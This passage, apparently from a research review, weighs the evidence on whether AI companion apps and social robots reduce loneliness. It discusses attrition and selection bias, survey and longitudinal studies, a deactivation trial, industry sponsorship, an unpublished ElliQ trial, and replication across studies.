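Now suppose 100 people, all scoring 46, download a different app that also does nothing. Over three months, half become 6 points less lonely and half become 6 points lonelier, all for reasons unrelated to the app, so the average stays at 46. The 50 who feel better credit the app, and 40 of them keep it, but the other 50 are disappointed, and only 10 of them keep it.

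Researchers who survey the 50 remaining users will find an average of 42.4, which is 3.6 points better than at the start. Adding a randomised control group wouldn't reveal the mistake if everyone in it kept answering the questionnaires. The control group's average would still be 46, so the app would appear to have produced a slightly larger benefit than the robot in the Tokyo trial.

Attrition can also make a companion look bad. If people use an app to get through a lonely spell and delete it once they have made friends, the long-term users will be the ones who are still lonely.

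People who keep a companion for years may also be quite different from people who get one from a researcher. De Freitas notes that in the trial comparing Replika with word games, a follow-up four weeks later showed that the games had been more habit-forming. Results for people assigned to Replika, good or bad, may therefore not apply to its most devoted users.

### One survey of Character.AI users

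*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in 2026. Participants rated their wellbeing on six items covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. When asked for their main reason for using the chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship.

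In a regression that adjusted for other recorded differences between people, those who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 standard deviations lower on wellbeing (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap was larger among those who used the chatbots more intensively or told them more about themselves.

A gap of 0.48 is slightly smaller than the one our harmless app produced. The team surveyed people only once, so we can't tell whether low wellbeing came before or after the companionship. Everyone in the survey used Character.AI, so general differences between its users and non-users can't explain the gap. But people who want companionship from a chatbot may differ from people who want entertainment. There is some evidence of this in the survey, where people with smaller social networks were more likely to choose companionship, though only by about three percentage points for each standard deviation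 of network size.

The same survey also linked more intensive use to higher wellbeing, but this is equally weak evidence of benefit. According to the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the intensity score includes time spent chatting, whether people are proud to tell others about their chatbots, and whether they would be sorry to lose them. The score therefore partly measures enthusiasm, and cheerful people may be more enthusiastic about most things.

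Who counts as a companion user also matters. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbots in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The figure of 0.48 comes from the smaller group, about 133 people.

The researchers also analysed conversations donated by 237 participants, and found people seeking emotional or social support in 80% of the sessions. But according to the supplement, people with lower wellbeing, and those who disclosed more to chatbots, were more likely to donate, so the conversations may be more troubled than those of typical users.

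In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), Diyi Yang, who leads the laboratory, said that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Her claim goes further than the data allow, because the researchers would have needed to measure how lonely the same people were when they weren't using AI.

### Following people for a year

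Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who was also senior author on the University of British Columbia trial, tried to find out which comes first, loneliness or turning to chatbots for companionship. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

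The researchers measured loneliness in two ways and tested whether each answer predicted changes in the other four months later.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No clear link |

This is better evidence than a single survey. The analysis relates increases in use to later increases in isolation, so a lifelong tendency to be lonely can't easily explain the result. The researchers also asked about relocations, break-ups, new relationships and new babies. Break-ups were followed by weaker social connection but not by more chatbot use, so break-ups probably don't explain the result either.

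Slow changes in a person's life or mood could make surveys appear to show that isolation and chatbot use each lead to the other. For example, someone sliding into depression might feel more isolated in March, start chatting more by July and feel worse still by November, even if the chatbot made no difference.

In Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says that the broader measure captures a more stable self-image, which we wouldn't expect chatbots to change. That is reasonable, but a company could use the same argument to excuse a trial in which its app had no effect on UCLA scale scores. We would call a result mixed if an app improved the answer to one question but left a broader measure unchanged, so this result is mixed too. Folk and Dunn also describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

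*Living with AI Companions*, a preprint from September 2026, follows Character.AI users for about a year. Several of the Stanford researchers worked on both studies and recruited from the same website over overlapping periods. Many of the same people probably took part in both, so we shouldn't count the studies as two independent findings.

Although the preprint is subtitled "Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction", the intensity of people's use at the start had no clear direct link with their wellbeing a year later (β = −0.03, p = 0.51). Neither did companionship use or self-disclosure. Here, β is the change in wellbeing, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation more use.

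The clearer link was with use at follow-up, which the researchers measured in the same survey as wellbeing. If we add the two parts they report, people whose use was one standard deviation higher at that point scored about 0.08 lower on wellbeing, which is a small difference. Adjusting for wellbeing a year earlier largely rules out the explanation that the heavier users had been unhappy all along, but people may have used chatbots more because their lives got worse during the year.

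The researchers attribute about a quarter of this difference to displacement, meaning that heavier users spend time with a chatbot instead of with people in person. But they asked about time with people only at follow-up, so they can't show that it had fallen. A user whose closest friend moved away in the eighth month might see fewer people, feel worse and use the chatbot more. Her answers would fit displacement even if her time with the chatbot hadn't replaced time with people.

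They also simulated how much people might have used chatbots at points between the two surveys. The link between use and lower wellbeing remained, but it weakened as the simulated use came closer to the level at the first survey. We would expect this if unhappiness leads people to use chatbots, but also if only recent use does harm.

The preprint also gives unusually clear evidence about who dropped out. Each extra standard deviation of wellbeing at the start lowered a person's odds of returning for the second survey by about 27%, and each extra standard deviation of intensity of use lowered them by about 37%. Happy, heavy users, whose answers might have weakened the link, were therefore especially likely to be missing. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. Some of this gap would have appeared even if nobody had changed, because less happy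 people were more likely to return.

Among those who returned, intensive users were more likely to have kept using the chatbots, with odds 1.95 times as high for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. People who had mainly wanted companionship were no more likely to continue than anyone else.

### Matching Replika users on Reddit

The Reddit study in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* tried to build a comparison group from people who had never taken part in a trial. The researchers found people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" in public Reddit forums. They collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

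The researchers drew one comparison group from forums about ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, a second from forums about voice assistants, and a third from forums about films and cute animals. For each person, they estimated a propensity score, the probability that someone with that posting history would belong to the Replika group. They based it on how often the person had posted, which words the person used, and how often the person had already expressed loneliness, depression and similar feelings. The researchers then compared people with similar scores, which left 1,984 Replika users.

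The study measured changes using a method called difference-in-differences. If the share of lonely posts rises from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% in a comparison group, the estimated effect is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 percentage points. This subtraction removes any difference between the groups that stays the same over time. The table shows the study's estimates in percentage points.

| Posts expressing | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice-assistant forums | Compared with film and animal forums |
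|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |

These figures show Replika's effect only if the groups' posts would have changed in parallel had nobody used it. To check this, the researchers looked at graphs of the year before and saw no systematic divergence. But people may look for a companion just after something has gone wrong. A man whose wife leaves him in May and who joins a Replika forum in June may have posted like everyone else through April. He would probably have written more about loneliness that summer even without Replika.

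The starting date also has to be right. People may use Replika for months before they post about it, and some may first post because they are upset. The paper mentions the distress after Replika abruptly removed its erotic roleplay feature. Others may post before they start. In one paraphrased example, a person who has been losing friends asks whether Replika could help with the loneliness.

The researchers collected people's entire posting histories, apparently including their posts in the Replika forums, which by definition all came after the starting date. Someone who explains to fellow users why he wanted a companion will write about being lonely, and a program that classifies posts may count this as a rise in loneliness. Repeating the analysis without the Replika forum posts would show whether the rise remains.

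The researchers acknowledge that other events in people's lives could explain the results and that their design can't establish causation. Given those limits, it is fair for Talayeh Aledavood, one of the team, to say in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

### Giving up AI for two weeks

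Several teams have randomly assigned people to use a companion, although the Reddit researchers argue that doing so would be neither practical nor ethical. Another option is to start with people who already use AI and randomly assign some of them to stop.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites.

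Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.03). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, which is 0.1 to 1.9 points on the full UCLA scale if its standard deviation is 10. The 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. The researchers found no clear effect on emotional state or overall wellbeing.

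Everyone was already a user, and participants were randomly assigned to stop or continue, so selection can't explain a difference between the groups at the start. This is a major advantage over all the studies above.

Selection can return if more people drop out of one group than the other. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, perhaps because the 14-day break came with an $80 bonus and the one-day break with $5.71. This would explain the whole effect only if the extra people who left the one-day group had improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed, which is unlikely. But a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations would bring the lower end of the interval to zero. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts in two ways and got similar estimates.

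The p-value of 0.03 also calls for some caution, because the researchers preregistered separate predictions about loneliness and emotional state, and a standard correction for testing both would raise it to just above 0.05. They also changed their main analysis after registering it, though they disclosed this and say the original method gave similar results.

Expectations are harder to rule out, since participants knew how long they had given up AI and could easily guess that the study was about its effect on their social lives. The one-day break was meant to reduce this problem by giving both groups some experience of stopping, but a day is a much smaller sacrifice than a fortnight. But people who were just trying to please the researchers would probably have reported better moods too.

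Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely, even though people could use AI again. They may have kept up new social habits, or kept answering as though the break had helped. People who had had ChatGPT accounts for longer benefited more. Those who used it for more hours a day did not, although we would expect them to gain most from stopping if AI was taking up time they would otherwise spend with friends.

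Even if the result is correct, it is weak evidence about companions. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected. Some people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI, such as a recipe. Giving up a Replika partner could have a very different effect, as it might free someone's evenings for friends or leave them with nobody to talk to. Everyone in the trial had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people most attached to it were probably missing.

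The French experiment is therefore stronger evidence about personal conversations with AI.

### Isolated and well-connected users

Companions seem likely to affect isolated people differently from others, but people disagree about whether isolated people do better or worse. A person with no friends may gain the most from a chatbot because it doesn't replace any friendships, but she may also be the most easily drawn away from the few people she does see.

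The Character.AI survey does not support the second view, although Stanford HAI's headline about "vulnerable users" suggests that it does. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the link between small social networks and low wellbeing differed between companionship users and others, and found no evidence that it did. Statistically, this is the same as testing whether companionship's link with wellbeing depends on how many friends someone has. People with few friends had lower wellbeing, and so did people seeking companionship, but wellbeing among people in both groups was not clearly lower than we would expect from adding the two differences together.

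Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, divided 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. The closer groups felt much more cared for and connected, which is not very surprising because the researchers had formed the groups partly by how close people felt to their AI. But the groups differed only slightly in loneliness, which suggests that someone can feel close to a chatbot and still be about as lonely as a person who treats it as a tool. However, lonelier people may have sought closer bonds in the first place, which could hide a benefit.

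Sahandi and Banks also list eight earlier attempts to classify users. One sorted users into groups such as "Fulfilled Dependent" and "Socially Challenged Frequent", based partly on how lonely they already were. Such groups describe who uses chatbots, but they can't show that the same chatbot helps one group and harms another.

The Tokyo and Harvard research provided only hints that isolated or lonely people benefit more, and regression to the mean could produce both hints. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else.

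To settle the question, a trial would have to randomise isolated and well-connected people separately and compare the two effects. This takes many more participants, because each effect comes from only half of the sample and both are uncertain. With equal numbers of isolated and well-connected people, the number needed in each trial group for 80% power is

n = 62.7 / (difference in d)².

If a companion reduced loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations among isolated people and did nothing for others, a trial would need about 700 people with the companion and 700 without it to detect that difference. This is four times as many as it would need to detect an overall effect of the same size. Most companion trials are far too small for this, but the French experiment, with 12,365 participants, is easily large enough.

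## Company involvement and unpublished trials

Large trials are expensive, and the companies that sell AI companions have money, robots and records of what their users do. Several of the studies described so far relied on these companies. Intuition Robotics surveyed its own ElliQ users, SECOM's staff handed out the questionnaires in Tokyo, and OpenAI's researchers worked with MIT on the month-long ChatGPT trial.

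These are quite different kinds of involvement, and they carry different risks. None of the biases in the table requires anyone to invent data.

| What the company does | How this can bias an honest study |
|---|---|
| Pays for the study | It can fund a comparison with a waitlist instead of a harder one, such as phone calls from a volunteer |
| Lends the devices | Researchers who hope to borrow robots again have a reason to write gently |
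| Employs some of the authors | People who believe in the product choose between several reasonable analyses, and decide which results go in the abstract |
| Collects the data | Participants may be less frank with the people who gave them the product |
| Controls the usage logs | It can release figures for keen users only, or count anyone who opened the app once as "active" |
| Decides what to publish | Favourable studies appear and the others stay in a drawer |

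Selective publication can by itself make an ineffective product look beneficial. Suppose a company runs four honest trials of a robot that has no effect, each with 20 people per group, and publishes only the best result. On average, that trial will show a benefit of about d = 0.33 by chance. A reader could check the published trial thoroughly and find no mistake, because the bias comes from leaving the other three unpublished.

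### The sponsorship effect in medicine

The best-known estimate of sponsorship bias comes from drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, Cochrane, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find results that favoured the product (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). By the first ratio, if 50 in every 100 independent studies found favourable results, we would expect about 64 in every 100 company-sponsored ones to do so.

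The usual signs of poor quality didn't explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well the two kinds of study randomised people, concealed the assignments or followed participants up. The company-sponsored studies did better on blinding, but their conclusions matched their results less often. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate" these biases. TranspariMED (2017) highlights two of the ways Lundh and colleagues suggested bias could enter, the framing of questions and selective reporting. Framing is harder to catch with a checklist, because researchers can choose an easy question and still run the trial well.

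Some of the gap may be legitimate, because companies have good reason to pay for large trials only for products that did well in early tests, and those products should succeed more often.

The effect probably has the same direction in studies of AI companions, but its size may differ. Lundh and colleagues searched for studies only up to 2015 and looked at medical products, not consumer apps or robots. Company involvement may bias companion research more, because participants know what they have been given and the outcome is usually their own rating of how they feel. Regulators also watch drug trials much more closely. Broadbent and colleagues describe ElliQ as a consumer device, so American rules that make sponsors post the results of many drug and device trials probably don't apply to it.

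The figure of 1.27 describes how often results are favourable. The reviewers couldn't combine the data on how large the effects were, so we can't correct a company's trial by taking 27% off its effect size. The estimate for harms comes from only four papers, and its interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it. The review also doesn't measure the bias of researchers who have built careers on warning about chatbots, and who may find a favourable result as awkward as a company finds a bad one.

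### The Flourish trial

Flourish is a wellbeing app with a chatbot called Sunnie, which asks about the user's mood, discusses it and suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial of the app with 486 undergraduates at Chapman University, the University of Washington and Foothill College. Survey software randomly assigned each student to the app or a waitlist for six weeks in autumn 2024. Students with the app were asked to use it at least two days a week, and the others carried on with whatever support their college offered.

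According to the paper's disclosures, two of the six authors, Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao, work for the app's maker, Flourish Science, and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. He also led the Harvard experiments on momentary loneliness and criticised the British Columbia trial in which a chatbot did no better than a journal. Readers should judge those criticisms on their merits, but they should also know about his shares. The other three authors led recruitment and data collection and declare no conflicts of interest. Nobody was paid for working on the study.

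The table shows average scores before the trial and at week 6. The last column shows the difference between the two groups' changes, divided by the standard deviation at the start. A positive number means the app group did better.

| Outcome (range of scores) | App | Waitlist | Advantage of the app (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings (0 to 36) | 18.9 → 19.4 | 18.5 → 17.2 | 0.26 |
| Negative feelings (0 to 36) | 12.8 → 12.3 | 13.4 → 12.9 | 0.01 |
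| Loneliness (3 to 9) | 5.6 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 5.4 | 0.17 |
| Belonging on campus (0 to 10) | 5.6 → 6.1 | 5.6 → 5.7 | 0.19 |
| Closeness to the college (1 to 7) | 3.3 → 3.5 | 3.2 → 3.3 | 0.14 |
| Resilience (6 to 30) | 18.7 → 19.3 | 19.0 → 18.7 | 0.21 |
| Mindfulness (0 to 30) | 15.2 → 15.0 | 15.4 → 13.7 | 0.25 |
| Flourishing (8 to 56) | 44.6 → 44.9 | 45.0 → 44.3 | 0.15 |

These benefits are small. The paper reports an effect size (d) of 0.33 for positive feelings, but that compares final scores, and the app group started with slightly higher scores. For loneliness, the 95% interval for the effect size runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.33. The best estimate is equivalent to 1.7 points on the full UCLA loneliness scale, if that scale has a standard deviation of 10.

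Six of the eight results in the table were statistically significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. The exceptions were negative feelings and closeness to the college. The researchers also found no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work. A strict correction for testing all twelve outcomes would leave none of them significant. Still, chance alone wouldn't often produce six benefits at once, even among outcomes that tend to rise and fall together.

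Expectations are a more serious alternative explanation. The researchers gave students in the app group a fairly strong hint by telling them they would be using a "science-based well-being app". Students who only wanted to be agreeable might also have reported less anxiety, but the hint was about wellbeing. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out demand characteristics without an active control group. They add that 58% of participants spontaneously described better overall wellbeing when asked what using the app was like, but the hint could have influenced these written comments as well as the questionnaire answers.

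Even so, this trial is better than most in the field. It was fairly large, and dropout was similar in both groups, with 74% of the app group and 70% of the waitlist answering the last survey. The analysis included students who hardly used the app. Anyone can download the data, materials and code and redo the calculations without asking the company.

Most of the choices that favour the company are in how the paper presents its results. The abstract lists the benefits but leaves out the null results for depression, anxiety and stress, although the paper reports them openly. The paper also says that students used the app 3.49 days a week, more than the researchers had asked for, and describes this as a sign of the app's "intrinsic appeal". But its counts for each two-week period work out at about 2.6 days a week, and only 43% of students met the two-day minimum throughout. Lundh and colleagues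 found the same kind of gap between results and conclusions in medicine.

In a May 2026 press release, Flourish Science went further, saying its randomised trials had shown reductions in symptoms of depression and anxiety. This trial found neither, so the claim, if correct, must rest on other trials.

The company is now sponsoring a larger trial with a planned 2,500 students, which Clinical Trials Finder's *Study of Student Flourishing* lists as recruiting. One group gets the app, another gets the app and a human "Flourish Buddy", and a third goes on a waitlist, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The larger sample will give a more precise estimate, but no group gets a buddy without the app, so if students with both do best, we won't know whether the buddy alone would have helped just as much.

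### The registered ElliQ trial

The robot ElliQ has been tested in a randomised trial, but the results don't seem to be public. In 2018 the Centre for Aging + Brain Health Innovation (CABHI), led by the Toronto hospital Baycrest, made an award for a study of ElliQ. Intuition Robotics (2019) announced the following January that CABHI would receive the first commercial units and test them with 100 older adults. According to The Robot Report, CABHI was ElliQ's first commercial buyer.

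The company said the study would test "the extent to which ElliQ will decrease" loneliness, and CABHI used almost the same words on its page about the award. Both assumed that the robot works. The registered research question is neutrally worded as "whether" ElliQ has an impact.

The design was good for its time. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, a copy of registry entry NCT03972787, describes a plan to recruit 100 people aged 70 or over who lived alone, 50 in Toronto and 50 in San Francisco. Half would have the social robot ElliQ for eight weeks while the others waited. Researchers would assess everyone at the start, in week 9 when the first group returned their robots, and in week 18. The waiting group would have the robot between the second and third assessments.

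The trial could have shown what happened to loneliness after people lost the robot, which very few companion studies have examined. The main outcome was the score on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale. One weakness was that the team installing the robots in people's homes included someone from Intuition Robotics.

The registry lists the trial as completed, with 54 participants instead of 100. PlainTrial, another site that copies registry entries, gives its dates as March 2019 to July 2020. The shortfall may be due to the pandemic, which began about a year in and would have made it hard to install robots in the homes of people over 70. More than six years later, searches turn up no published results.

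Registered trials can lack results for innocent reasons. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Humanoid Robot vs Treatment as Usual for Loneliness* describes a planned trial of a robot called Grace with 74 care-home residents. The registry lists it as withdrawn, which means it stopped before enrolling anyone. The ElliQ trial, by contrast, had 54 participants and finished.

Meanwhile, favourable results from weaker studies reached the public. During the pandemic, The Robot Report reported that Intuition Robotics had found ElliQ "effective in reducing loneliness" among its test users. In their 2024 article, Broadbent and colleagues describe beta tests with about 200 people in 2018 and 2019 as successful, but note that the results "were not published academically". They call for randomised trials but don't mention the one that had already finished. Three of the eight authors worked for Intuition Robotics,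 including its chief executive, Dor Skuler. The company had announced the trial five years earlier.

In July 2024, Elizabeth Broadbent called a randomised trial the next step and described it to Demaitre as "half with ElliQ and half with something else". She may not have known about the Toronto trial, or she may have wanted a more rigorous one, since "something else" suggests an active control group.

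We don't know why the results are missing, and there is no evidence that the company suppressed them. The trial may have found no significant effect, which would be likely even if ElliQ helps. With 27 people per group and a true effect of d = 0.3, it had only about a one-in-three chance of a significant result, even after adjusting for starting scores. A small, inconclusive trial interrupted by a pandemic is hard to publish, and the researchers may have moved on to other work.

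The contract may also have left the company with no power to stop publication. CABHI's template contract, the *Industry Innovation Partnership Program Agreement*, gives the care organisations ownership of the data they collect. They may publish their findings from six months after the project ends, provided they leave out the company's confidential information. If the ElliQ contract followed this template, the researchers could decide whether to publish.

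The missing results matter even if they were inconclusive. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's eight controlled robot studies had 410 participants in total, so another 54 would add usefully to the evidence. Public money is also at stake. Washington State's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes, began paying for ElliQ in 2026, according to *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that Skuler co-wrote.

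### What companies can contribute

Research on robots would be much harder without companies. Broadbent told Demaitre that even a Paro seal costs around $3,000 to $5,000, and that academics can't afford to hand out many robots. A group of 81 people is large enough to detect an effect of d = 0.3 after adjusting for starting scores. Buying a seal for each of them would cost roughly $240,000 to $400,000, although participants could take turns with a smaller number.

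Companies also have records that nobody else can collect. Broadbent and colleagues needed the company's logs to find that people who ignored the ElliQ survey had used the robot on fewer days, which is a reason to doubt the survey's favourable results. Cachia and colleagues gave up this advantage in the Flourish trial to protect students' privacy. They asked students to copy usage figures from the app instead of collecting the data from the company's servers.

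The need for large studies is a weaker argument for company involvement, at least for software, because researchers can study an app that anyone can download without the manufacturer's help. The very large French experiment let people choose their own AI tool. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, tested an AI mental health app with 1,964 Mexican women in a trial conducted from the University of Texas at Austin.

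People with ties to a company sometimes publish results that are unfavorable to it. The Flourish paper reports no benefit for depression or anxiety, and OpenAI's researchers reported that heavier ChatGPT users ended the month lonelier. This is good evidence that those results weren't suppressed, but weaker evidence about a company's research in general, because the company may have left other studies unpublished or other questions unasked. The ChatGPT trial, for instance, had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't test whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

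### Matching safeguards to risks

Disclosure helps readers see where to look for bias, but it doesn't remove any. Other safeguards work better, although each deals with only part of the problem.

| Risk | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company funds an easy comparison | Independent researchers choose the control group | They may not have the budget for a harder one |
| Researchers depend on borrowed devices | A public body buys them | The buyer may also want the product to succeed |
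| Authors with a stake favour certain analyses | Preregistration, public data and public code | The abstract can still lead with the good news |
| Participants are polite to company staff | Outsiders deliver the product and ask the questions | Participants still know what they received |
| The company releases selected logs | A written agreement, made beforehand, to hand over every participant's records | Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the records are complete |
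| Unfavourable results stay private | A right to publish, and a duty to post the main results in the registry | Someone has to enforce the duty |

The Flourish trial was preregistered, its data are public, and outside researchers collected the answers. However, it lacked a demanding control group, and both corresponding authors had ties to the company. A hospital was in charge of the ElliQ trial, and the funder bought the robots. That arrangement appears more independent, but readers can learn far more from the Flourish trial because its results are available.

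A public funder isn't always neutral either. Under CABHI's template, CABHI receives a royalty if a care organisation helps to develop a product that later goes on sale. The template also allows a project to end early if interim results suggest that it won't achieve what its backers hoped. That saves money, but a project stopped early may never produce a paper, so the funder should publish whatever the project had found by then.

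A right to publish doesn't ensure that results are published. CABHI's template already lets it withhold payments until it receives the final report. Funders could also withhold the last payment until the main results are in the public registry, even when a trial recruited too few people or found no effect.

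## Replication across teams and product versions

Even if every trial of an AI companion were made public, many claims would still rest on a single study. A single result can be due to chance, an unusual group of participants or something particular to the research team. The usual check is for another team to repeat the study.

### What counts as a replication

In a direct replication, researchers repeat a study as closely as they can with new participants, keeping the same product, kind of people, comparison group and outcome. In a conceptual replication, they test the same idea in a different way, perhaps with another chatbot or questionnaire. A direct replication mainly shows whether the original result was a fluke, while a conceptual one shows how widely it applies. When a conceptual replication finds no effect, researchers can't easily tell why, because any of the changes could be responsible.

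A replication fails when its result is hard to reconcile with the original, not merely when it misses statistical significance. Suppose a trial with 35 people per group finds a benefit of d = 0.44, and a repeat of the same size finds a nonsignificant 0.15. The difference is 0.29, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 1.0, so both trials could easily be measuring the same effect. If a repeat with 400 people per group found 0.15, the 95% interval for its estimate would run from about 0.01 to 0.29, and the original estimate would probably be too high.

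Like pooling, replication doesn't correct a mistake that all the studies share, such as regression to the mean in studies without a control group.

### Harvard and British Columbia

De Freitas contrasts the British Columbia trial, in which a chatbot did no better than a journal, with his own finding that companions relieve loneliness. The two teams asked different questions, so the trial is not a failed replication. It is most comparable to the week-long Harvard experiment.

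| | Harvard | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Loneliness just before and after each chat | UCLA scale before the trial and on day 15 |
| Length | 7 days | 14 days |
| Comparison | Answering the loneliness questions once a day | Writing one sentence a day, or texting another student |
| Participants | American online panel, average age 40 | Students in their first term |
| Chatbot's model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini |

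The two results are compatible, and they mostly agree where they overlap. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the British Columbia trial, told 404 Media that people feel better right after talking to a chatbot. In the Harvard experiment, that relief had apparently gone by the next day's chat. A companion that gives relief for an evening but changes nothing by the following week would produce both sets of results.

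Each finding has some support from further studies. The 21-day trial that compared Replika with word games is a conceptual replication of the British Columbia result. It had a different team, product and comparison activity, and it also found no clear effect on lasting loneliness. Li's thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), describes the same 296 students as the journal article, so it doesn't count as another study. The other controlled Replika study, in which users were less lonely for five months, is harder to reconcile with the word-game trial because both teams tested the same app. But the studies had different comparison groups and lengths, and Replika may have changed between them.

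De Freitas and colleagues replicated their own main finding. In their first experiment, they told the chatbot Jessie that it was "very talkative" and could "talk nonstop for hours". A year later they moved Jessie to a newer model, gave it a memory, made it calmer, had it check in after two minutes of silence and added a filter for explicit language. Loneliness still fell after a chat, and again in the next two experiments. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but demand characteristics could still explain the result, since the same team asked much the same questions each time.

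Another of their findings held up less well. In April 2023, people about to talk to the chatbot expected to feel lonelier afterwards than they actually felt (d = 0.47). In April 2024, one group predicted that each chat would reduce loneliness by an average of 4.4 points, and the group that did chat had an average reduction of 5.9 (d = 0.10). The gap was not significant on any single day or in the team's main statistical model. It was significant only in a test that apparently treated each person's seven daily ratings as coming from seven different people. De Freitas and colleagues still write in the abstract that consumers underestimate AI companions. They suggest that ChatGPT had raised expectations between the two studies. If so, a repeated study can also get a different result because the public has changed, in this case within a year.

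### Robots

Researchers rarely replicate robot studies closely. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh, 2019) covers 27 randomised trials with children or older adults. The trials used 15 different robots, and their measures varied too much for the reviewers to pool the results. Half of the trials had 34 participants or fewer, and only six included a follow-up after the programme ended.

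All 27 papers reported at least one positive result, although in most of them the robot made no difference or did worse on other outcomes. As with the small chatbot studies of college students, so many successes suggest that researchers had several outcomes to choose from, or that some unsuccessful trials were never published.

Two Canadian trials in the review come close to a replication. Both used NAO, a small humanoid robot, to help children through needle procedures. In one, 57 children having vaccinations felt less pain and distress with a robot that used cognitive behavioural techniques than with a nurse alone. In the other, 40 children with cancer had either a robot that offered support and breathing exercises or one that sang and danced. The children with the dancing robot pulled away from the needle less. Every child in that trial had a robot, so it couldn't confirm that robots help,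 but it does make it less likely that the cognitive behavioural techniques caused the benefit in the vaccination trial.

The promising finding that Paro, a robotic seal, reduces depression hasn't held up. Abbott and colleagues found that care-home staff and residents often said in interviews that robotic pets improved residents' mood. But when the reviewers pooled four randomised trials of Paro, they found no clear effect on depression (0.09, −0.21 to 0.39, where a positive number means more depression with Paro). A fifth trial, which they couldn't include in the calculation, also found no effect.

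This makes a medium-sized benefit unlikely, but a later review was less discouraging. In *Effectiveness of Robot Interventions for Cognitive and Psychological Outcomes among Older Adults*, Noh and Shim (2023) pooled four trials of robotic pets for people with cognitive impairment and estimated an effect of −0.40 (−0.83 to 0.03), this time favouring the robots. They rated six of the review's ten trials at high risk of bias and none at low risk. The two reviews covered different years and populations, and their intervals overlap. Together, they suggest that Paro's effect on depression is unproven, though a small benefit remains possible.

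The evidence on agitation is more consistent. Abbott and colleagues estimated a reduction of 0.32 from two trials of Paro, and Noh and Shim estimated 0.31 from four trials of robots, although the reviews probably count some of the same residents. The results for medication conflict. One team reported that residents with Paro needed lower doses of behavioural and pain medicines, while two others found no significant change in the number of medicines residents took. These teams weren't testing quite the same thing, since a dose can fall while the number of medicines stays the same.

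For loneliness, Abbott and colleagues found two trials, one of Paro and one of the robot dog AIBO. Each had reported a significant benefit, but the pooled effect was not significant, at −0.51 (−1.24 to 0.22). This can happen when two small trials find benefits of very different sizes, because the calculation then allows for a wide range of true effects. Abbott and colleagues also used unadjusted scores, which may have made each result less precise than in the original paper.

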